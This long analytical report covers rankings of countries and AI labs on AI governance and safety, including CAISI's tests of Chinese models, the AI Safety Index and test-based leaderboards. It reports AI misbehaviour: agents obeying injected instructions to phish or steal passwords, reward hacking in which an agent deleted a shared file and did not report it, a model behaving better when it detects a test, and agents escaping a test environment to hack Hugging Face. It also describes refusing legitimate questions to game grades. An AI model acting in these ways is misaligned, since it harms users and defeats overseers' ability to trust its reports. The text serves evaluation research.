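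### Who ranks countries on AI

Two of the four main indices come from a group in Beijing led by Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) graded 40 countries on 43 indicators under four headings: how much AI a country develops, the conditions for governing it, the country's laws and other instruments, and how well governance works. Countries with more than 60 points are in Tier 1, those with 50 to 60 in Tier 2, and the rest in Tier 3. A Chinese national research programme and Beijing's city government paid for the work.

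The group's *Global Index for AI Safety* (February 2025) assesses the same number of countries on 12 measures. These cover cybersecurity and AI incidents, national safety institutes, laws and technical frameworks, research, participation in international meetings, and planning for existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival).

The Global Index on Responsible AI is mainly about human rights. A South African think tank produces it with funding from the Canadian and British governments. For the second edition, the think tank hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence. The Global Center on AI Governance's announcement, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, describes an attempt to separate the rules a country has adopted from evidence that anyone applies them.

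Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the ranking with the widest coverage. Its Government AI Readiness Index 2025 (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 countries on 69 indicators of how far each government can use AI to benefit the public. The company's chief executive writes in the same report that her team has supported many governments with their AI plans. The World Bank was in a similar but more serious position when it sold advice to countries it ranked. Nobody has shown that Oxford Insights' work with governments affected a score.

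### Five countries in four indices

| Country | AGILE Index 2025 (40 countries) | Global Index for AI Safety (40) | Oxford Insights 2025, corrected (195) | Global Index on Responsible AI (135) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2nd | 1st (76.0 points) | 1st | 53.3 points |
| China | 1st | 3rd (72.7) | 8th | 43.6 points |
| United Kingdom | Among the "all-round leaders" | 2nd (74.6) | 3rd | 7th |
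| Singapore | Among the "all-round leaders" | 6th (65.1) | 7th | 45.2 points |
| India | Among the "foundation seekers", the weakest group | 15th (27.5) | 27th | Outside Asia's top five |

China comes first in one index and scores below the Kyrgyz Republic in another. The indices disagree mostly because the rankers chose to count different things.

The AGILE Index gives credit for research papers, patents, data centres and private investment, which helps the two countries with the most AI. The United States and China swapped places between the first edition and the second. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the repeal of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. They attribute China's rise to its "more consistent and stable" policies.

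The index is funded by Chinese public money and ranks China first, so people may suspect bias. But five months earlier, after Trump had repealed the order, the same group ranked the United States first in its safety index, which counts against simple favouritism. The repeal was also a real change in safety policy, so it isn't absurd for an index of AI governance to deduct points for it.

China's low place in the Oxford Insights index is due in large part to one of the six pillars, the government's own use of AI, where China scored 49 and the United States scored 93. Iida and colleagues think the index probably understates China's position because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. China compared better with the United States on the pillars closest to safety. It led on governance, by 91 to 82.5, and was only a point behind on resilience, which includes preparing for new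 risks to safety and security. The overall rank would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know which government takes more care over AI.

The Global Index on Responsible AI gives more weight to binding rules that protect people's rights, and European countries fill its top ten places. The Kyrgyz Republic, with 51.6 points, is ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China, although Oxford Insights ranks it 119th. Kenya is only four points behind China in the Global Index but 60 places behind it in the Oxford index. Oxford Insights gives India 96 out of 100 for policy capacity, more than the United States gets, while Zeng's group finds India especially weak in AI development and in laws and other governance instruments.

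AI rankings often disagree like this about the same country. An Inter-American Development Bank paper, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), reports that the major rankings of AI readiness and governance have average correlations of only 33% to 47%. Squaring those figures shows that a country's score in one index typically accounts for about 11% to 22% of the variation in another. A government with a bad grade in one index can therefore usually find a better one in another.

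### Do the indices measure safety?

AI rankings of countries mostly count policies and institutions. In the Global Index for AI Safety, a country gets credit for having a safety institute and for having a relevant law, and most of the laws counted are about cybersecurity or information security in general.

Argentina shows how badly this can go wrong. It came 13th, just ahead of Italy and India, although it had taken part in none of the ten international activities that the index counts. Its one entry on the list of national AI safety institutions was the "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security". The security ministry created that unit to use AI against crime, and the unit doesn't test AI models for dangerous abilities. The index's source for the entry is a government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime. The Spanish word *seguridad* means both "safety" and "security", as *anquan*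 does in Chinese.

The treatment of accidents is a bigger problem. Both Beijing indices lower a country's score for recorded AI incidents, relying largely on an OECD database that draws on news reports. This penalises countries with a free press and many English-language newspapers, and gives governments a reason to keep accidents quiet.

The pillar on existential risk has a different weakness. Governments' strategies make up 60% of the score and companies' strategies the other 40%. The *Global Index for AI Safety* found that no government had a strategy, so all 40 scored zero on that part. For companies, it used grades from a private American index, which covered firms in only three of the countries and gave none of them higher than a D+. The pillar therefore provides very little information about the other 37 countries beyond their governments' lack of a strategy.

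The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to measuring practice than a count of strategies does. It found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework, and in 45% of such cases in poorer regions. It also found credible evidence that 35 governments had misused AI. But the index covers topics such as welfare decisions, surveillance and workers' rights, and a country could do well on all of them even if its laboratories failed to notice that a new model could help someone make a virus.

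None of the four shows whether a country's companies test their models honestly, whether thieves could copy the weights, or whether officials would hear about an accident in time to act.

### How governments used their rank

Oxford Insights published its 2025 index that December, and several governments quickly publicised their results. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced a rise of 14 places in *+14 spots in a year* (2025). Egypt's communications ministry said the country had also climbed 14 places, to 51st, and now ranked first in Africa, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026). AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) reported that Cambodia's ministry called the country's rise from 145th to 118th "remarkable progress".

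The Philippine press reported that the country had climbed seven places to 49th in the Government AI Readiness Index. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) took this as a sign of growing confidence in the country's AI policies. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) also noted the country's low scores for infrastructure and resilience.

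In January 2026 Oxford Insights issued a new version, with a footnote saying that the December version behind this news had contained incorrect scores and rankings. The Philippines moved up another six places, to 43rd, which was almost as large as the climb that Philippine newspapers had reported. Its governance score rose from 70.84 to 83.34. China dropped from sixth to eighth, Britain and France swapped second and third place, and Ukraine and Egypt each lost one place.

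The climbs were also doubtful because the ranking had changed what it measured. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the 2025 edition had a broader scope and a new set of pillars. Some of a country's 14-place rise may have come from that change. China rose from 23rd to eighth in the same year, and its government seems unlikely to have improved that much in twelve months.

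The weights also matter. A plain average of the six pillar scores first published for the Philippines is about 62, but its overall score was 57.76, so its weaker pillars must have counted for more than its stronger ones. The country already had 84.5 points for policy, so officials who wanted a better rank would have gained more from adding computing power or expanding the AI industry than from writing another policy document. Those changes may be good for the economy, but they have little to do with safety.

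It is harder to find a government that changed a policy because of any of these indices. South Africa had no national AI strategy at the time of the first AGILE Index and had published one by the second. Between the two editions of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average number of its topics covered by developing countries' policies rose from 2.5 to 4.7, and 78% of these countries' frameworks are not binding. This is consistent with governments complying only on paper, but they had many other reasons to write about AI after ChatGPT appeared. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of these indices the way Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of Doing Business.

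Governments can also try to improve their rank by supplying better information. Oxford Insights invites them to send evidence of their work for the next edition of its ranking. This small form of cooperation probably improves the data, although the governments with the most staff to prepare submissions will gain the most from it.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

Unlike these private indices, the US government's tiers had official consequences. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted the world's countries into three groups to decide who could buy advanced American AI chips.

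The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, were in the top tier and could buy chips with few limits. The bottom tier was about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, and the rule in effect barred them from buying the chips. The more than 100 countries in the middle could each import up to roughly 50,000 of the then-leading chips through 2027, outside certain exceptions. For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI had put 100,000 such chips into a single data centre in Memphis in 2024.

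The rule offered a few ways around the quota. Small orders didn't count towards it, and a government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. Large cloud companies from top-tier countries could apply for a special status that let them build in middle-tier countries, as long as they kept most of their computing power in top-tier countries. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

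These tiers reflected a country's ties to the United States and the risk that its chips would end up in China, not its work on AI safety. A middle-tier government could not have moved up by passing a law on testing models. But the tiers are the closest thing so far to an official international grading of countries on AI, and the reaction was quick.

The tiers put ten European Union members in the top group and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, in the middle. The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's own interest. Poland, a NATO member that spends heavily on American weapons, objected to being treated as less trustworthy than its neighbours. Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were also in the middle tier. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, also attacked the rule, because it stood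 to lose sales.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department's stated reasons included that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

The allied complaints cited in that statement were one reason among several, and they may not have been the main one. The new administration wanted to sell more chips abroad, Nvidia had lobbied hard, and it was politically convenient to accuse the previous government of insulting allies. That week Trump was also visiting the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle tier, were negotiating to buy very large numbers of chips.

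There is also little sign that the tiers damaged cooperation on AI safety. Singapore and Kenya, both in the middle tier, stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, as did the EU. But this was a very weak test, because the quotas never took effect and a government that expected the rule to change had good reason to wait.

### From tiers to separate deals

The Trump administration replaced the tiers with country-by-country negotiations. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

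Separate deals avoid the insult of a published second tier. They also let each government argue its case in private and get better terms without anyone having to explain why its neighbour did not. But outsiders cannot tell what a government must do to qualify, whereas in February 2025 a government that wanted more chips from the US could read the requirements in the rule.

The latest US chip rule depends on who uses the chips. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them, through data centres outside China. The rule doesn't rank Malaysia below Poland, but a Malaysian data centre may lose its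 chip supply if it provides that much computing power to Chinese companies. The rule still singles out China, and it took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### American tests of Chinese models

While the chip policy was changing, another part of the Commerce Department began publishing comparisons of American and Chinese AI. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. It has since been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. The agency that compares the two countries' AI is therefore also responsible for advancing the interests of one of them.

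The first comparison appeared on September 30, 2025. CAISI ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones through 19 sets of tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. In the safety tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. When testers hid hostile instructions in the material given to AI agents, agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey them as agents running on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

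Four more evaluations had followed by the end of July 2026.

| Chinese model | Published | Abilities | Safeguards and censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind older American models at hacking and software tasks | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Not a main finding |
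| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Level with an American model from six months earlier | Mixed, with better resistance to tricks than other Chinese open models |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

The figure of eight months comes from a method that psychologists use to mark exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the two:

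- Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts models' abilities to a scale on which every 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the Chinese model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by roughly 13, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time. CAISI turned the score into a date by finding the American model with similar abilities, GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

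DeepSeek had reported that its model was only about two months behind. The two estimates differ largely because they relied on different tests. On three sets of published maths problems, DeepSeek V4 scored between 96% and 97%, close to the best American results. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

Private tests are harder to cheat on, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, but they also prevent anyone in China from checking the scoring. CAISI reduced this problem by choosing its tests before it saw the results and by repeating one of DeepSeek's own published tests to confirm that it had set up the model properly. It also published a finding that favoured the Chinese company, which it would presumably have left out if it only wanted to make China look bad. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than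 the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests, whereas in September 2025 CAISI had found the American model cheaper.

Britain joined the United States in assessing Kimi K3. NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a few days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so it could break into a small, badly defended network without help, at least if someone first gave it a way in. This was a useful warning for anyone who defends such networks. But the testers could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks. For the American models, they could switch off the outer safeguards and use many more tasks.

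### What critics and Beijing objected to

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Much of the criticism was about this framing. In the essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, an open-source developer, accused the government of confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to servers in China, with the downloadable model, which does not send data there when people run it on their own computers.

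Hartford is right about the data, but the objection doesn't apply to the other results, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to steal passwords will do so wherever it runs. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) made a narrower complaint, that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2. That complaint is fair, and it applies to any published grade of AI models, since a new model may appear the same week.

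In two cases, American politicians used the results to argue against using Chinese AI, without proposing to help DeepSeek fix its model. Congressman Darin LaHood hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) presented the work as a way for businesses to avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

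The Chinese government's strongest complaints in 2026 were about other American actions. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials accused the company of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied that the United States was politicising technology and "stigmatizing Chinese companies". It also argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). When American intelligence agencies later issued a joint warning about distillation, the foreign ministry dismissed it as smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

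These statements show that Beijing resents public accusations against its AI companies, but not that it resents test scores themselves. An accusation of theft with sanctions attached is a much bigger provocation than a finding that a model is eight months behind, and the same government issued both within weeks of each other.

### Did the tests affect cooperation?

It is somewhat reassuring that ten months of unflattering public tests did not make official AI talks between the United States and China impossible. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 on May 1, 2026, and Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks later that month. The Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, and in September the two presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

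This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was very little cooperation for the tests to damage. China has never belonged to the network of AI institutes. CAISI didn't need anyone's permission for most of this work, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai let people download their models. To retaliate by refusing access, a Chinese company would have had to stop releasing its weights, and it would have lost users everywhere.

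That protection disappears when a company keeps its best model private, or when testers need to know something they can't learn from the weights, such as whether a model misbehaved during training. The difficulty of hosting Kimi K3 hints at this problem. Testers needed the developers' help to test American models with their safeguards off, and a Chinese developer that expects an "adversary" label has little reason to offer the same help.

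It is just as hard to say whether the tests made Chinese models safer. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking and other tricks than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. Z.ai's engineers may have worked on this weakness because they had read the earlier reports, because customers wanted safer agents, or because developers everywhere were getting better at fixing it. Z.ai also wasn't the company that CAISI had criticised. The obvious comparison is between DeepSeek's models before and after September 2025 on the same security tests, but the main findings on V4 were about ability and cost.

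Researchers cannot separate the effect of these tests from the rest of the rivalry. In the same period the United States tightened and loosened its chip controls, accused Chinese companies of copying, and threatened sanctions. Any of these could make a Chinese official less willing to share an accident report. Researchers might get somewhat further by comparing Chinese developers that CAISI has named with similar ones it has ignored, and counting how often each group publishes safety results or gives foreign testers early access. The answer would still be rough, because there are only a few such companies.

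Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun to build a state-led safety test covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Beijing as wanting to write the rules for AI as well as build it. Nothing suggests that the Chinese test is a response to CAISI, and a government has good reasons to test the models its citizens use.

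But the two countries already publish figures that are hard to compare. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at around 3%, the lowest on record. That could be consistent with a lag of eight months, since models that score within a few points of each other on an easy test can be far apart on a hard one. If each government then grades the other's safety with its own private test, officials in the new dialogue may spend their time arguing about whose scores are right.

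## Should AI labs be ranked in public?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so rankers could grade those companies instead of their governments. Several private groups already do. Their rankings give the public some useful comparisons, but there is little evidence so far that the rankings have made any lab safer. Outside assessors who work inside the labs have learned much more than the rankers, but the labs control a good deal of what these assessors can publish.

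### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known ranking of labs is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It uses the index to make companies' practices comparable and put "reputational pressure" on them. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

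- Risk assessment: whether the company tests for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the tests
- Current harms: results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military work
- Safety frameworks: the company's written rules for handling dangerous models
- Existential safety: its plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities
- Governance: its legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers
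- Information sharing: what it tells the public and governments, and its record on proposed safety laws

The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to June 3. They also emailed each company 35 questions, about half of them on whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

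| Company | Country | Score (out of 4.3) | July 2026 | December 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
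| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the individual letter grades. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a D- at 0.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. If three experts graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from a C to a B, its domain score would rise by a third of a point and its overall score by about 0.056, enough to lift either company into the next grade. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

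Changes to the index may also explain part of the movement between editions. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and a new expert joined the panel.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the experts are prominent advocates of action on the dangers of advanced AI. Their views might make all the grades harsher without changing the order of the companies. But a few indicators favour companies that agree with the ranker. One gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing a call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

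### Which changes can be traced to the index?

Meta made the clearest improvement, rising from sixth place to fourth. The experts credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. But the institute notes that five American companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Those deadlines gave companies enough reason to write the documents, even without the pressure of a D grade.

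Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, but he did not name a policy that any company had changed, and no company appears to have credited the index with changing one. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing companies' progress on practices that only the index rewards, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy in full, with their progress on practices that the law also requires.

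While the institute was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. They still hold the top four places. A ranking puts little pressure on companies that lower their standards together, since none of them falls behind the others. The institute tries to avoid this by grading against absolute standards, but most newspaper headlines were about who came first.

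Labs also seem slow to act on more specific criticism. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of advanced models since March 2023. Of these, 179 met its test for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no public record that the company had made a specific, proportionate fix and said what prompted it. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the true rate of inaction is presumably lower. But if labs rarely acknowledge acting on a specific finding, it will be hard to show that a letter grade changed what they did.

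Five companies answered the survey in July 2026, the same number that Cumming (2025) reported for December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, so participation is no longer growing. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond in 2026. xAI had answered for the previous edition and received a D. It may have stopped cooperating because of the grade, but Meta and Z.ai had also received a D, and both answered. xAI had also become part of SpaceX since then, which may have changed who dealt with such requests.

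The four companies that didn't answer hold the bottom four places. They may be less safe, or the experts may have known less about them. The experts had to judge mainly from what companies publish, and the institute admits that this makes it hard to tell poor safety from poor transparency.

### Reading a company table as a country table

Five of the nine companies are American and three are Chinese, so readers may see the index as a contest between the two countries. The American companies average 1.78, which would be a C-, and the Chinese companies average 0.74, which would be a D-.

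Scores vary too much within a country for the country averages to be useful. American companies scored from 0.65 to 2.66, and xAI scored lower than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. A Chinese government official who read the table as a judgement on American AI could cite Anthropic or xAI to support opposite conclusions.

Mistral came last, although it is French and the EU has some of the strictest AI laws in the world. The experts thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own initiative. A company can therefore get a bad grade despite strong rules where it is based, or get credit for rules it had no part in making.

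Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. The complaint is partly fair, because one indicator rewards companies for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But an open developer can publish a safety framework as easily as a closed one, and Mistral had not published one.

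Some of the press grouped companies by country. MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that the "three Chinese developers" ranked in the bottom half, and it mistakenly swapped the positions of two of them, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. Of those two, only Z.ai had answered the institute's questions. A company has less reason to answer next time if the press confuses it with one from the same country that didn't.

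### Grading models by testing them

The institute grades companies largely on what they disclose, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A ranker can avoid this assumption by testing the models directly, as the US government does with Chinese models.

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which contains results from 17 sets of safety tests. One set measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

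Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's two best models cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate of any model tested, so a single grade for Google would describe neither model well.

These results don't divide neatly by country either. Open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot did badly, but so did one from the American chipmaker Nvidia, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The two models that did even worse, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, are both American.

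FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ranked four American models by how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a grade such as C+, and it gives a company a clear target. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard built from defences that other developers already use.

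Percentages from tests need more care. On Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, one attempt to get round the safeguards had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Both numbers sound small, but an attacker can try again. If 50 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be:

- GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%
- Gemini 4 Neon: 1 − 0.943⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

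Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may close the attacker's account long before the fiftieth attempt. Still, a score close to zero could make either model look safer than it is.

Organizations that base their rankings on tests can have interests of their own. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but its results include a version of an Nvidia model labelled with the name of Gray Swan's own product line, Cygnet.

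### How a test score can go wrong

A test measures how a model behaves while being tested, which advanced models can sometimes detect. Suppose model A cheats on 20% of real tasks but only 1% of tasks it identifies as likely tests, and it identifies 90% of the ranker's tasks this way. Model B never identifies a task as a likely test and cheats on 5% of all tasks.

- Model A's measured rate: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%
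- Model B's measured rate: 5%

The ranker would put A ahead of B, although A cheats four times as often in real work.

Developers can also train a model towards a test, on purpose or not. If a company rewards a model for doing well in scenarios that resemble a well-known benchmark, the model may become more honest or may just learn what that benchmark looks like. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that outsiders find it hard to tell which has happened. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, but a company can still write similar ones to train on, and a popular ranking gives it more reason to do so.

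According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents went further in July 2026, breaking out of a controlled test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

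Labs use more than tests to evaluate their own models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods: fixed tests, monitoring models during training and use, and audits in which people try to expose bad behaviour. A ranker who can only buy access to the finished model has to rely mostly on tests.

### What happened when surgeons and restaurants got public grades

Rankings of AI labs are too new for a good study of their effects, but economists have studied public grades for other businesses and professionals for decades. Two American cases are especially useful because closer research cast doubt on their apparent success.

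In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But deaths after bypass surgery were also falling in states that didn't publish them. In a 1996 survey of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

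Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards were published. They included all heart attack patients, whether or not they had an operation, so surgeons could not improve the result by turning people away. Bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and outcomes got worse for the sickest. At least in the short run, the report cards did more harm than good.

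An AI company could raise its score by making its models refuse hard questions. A model that refuses every question about viruses will do well on a test of biological misuse, but it won't help a doctor who needs to ask about them. Gray Swan could guard against this by also scoring needless refusals. A company might also avoid looking for dangerous abilities in its models if finding them would lower its grade.

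In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, customers took notice of the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was some of the best evidence that publishing a simple grade protects people.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the evidence in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Using more data, they found that southern California had suffered an unusually large salmonella outbreak before the grades began, and that illness fell there because the outbreak faded, not because of the grades. They found no sign that grading had reduced illness. Even the higher hygiene scores are open to doubt, because inspectors may be tempted to raise an 89 to a 90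 so that a restaurant gets an A instead of a B.

In both cases, officials could count deaths and hospital admissions and compare hundreds of restaurants or surgeons. A ranking of AI labs would cover only nine labs, whose models change every few months, and there is no agreed measure of harm. The ranking could therefore do a lot of good or damage before anyone could prove it.

### Assessors inside the labs

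The alternative to grading from outside is to let assessors in and restrict what they publish, as nuclear companies and bank examiners do.

In early 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, ran a trial assessment of four AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and explained how they monitored those models. Each company received a private report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then gave the public information that nobody could have learned from company policies. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

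METR made concessions in exchange for this access. Any company could leave the trial without the public hearing of it. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An assessor that wants companies to give it access again can't easily rank them.

The labs have since agreed to closer scrutiny. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team's six members can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

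A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. If a lab asks for a delay just before it releases a model, the public may get a warning too late to use it.

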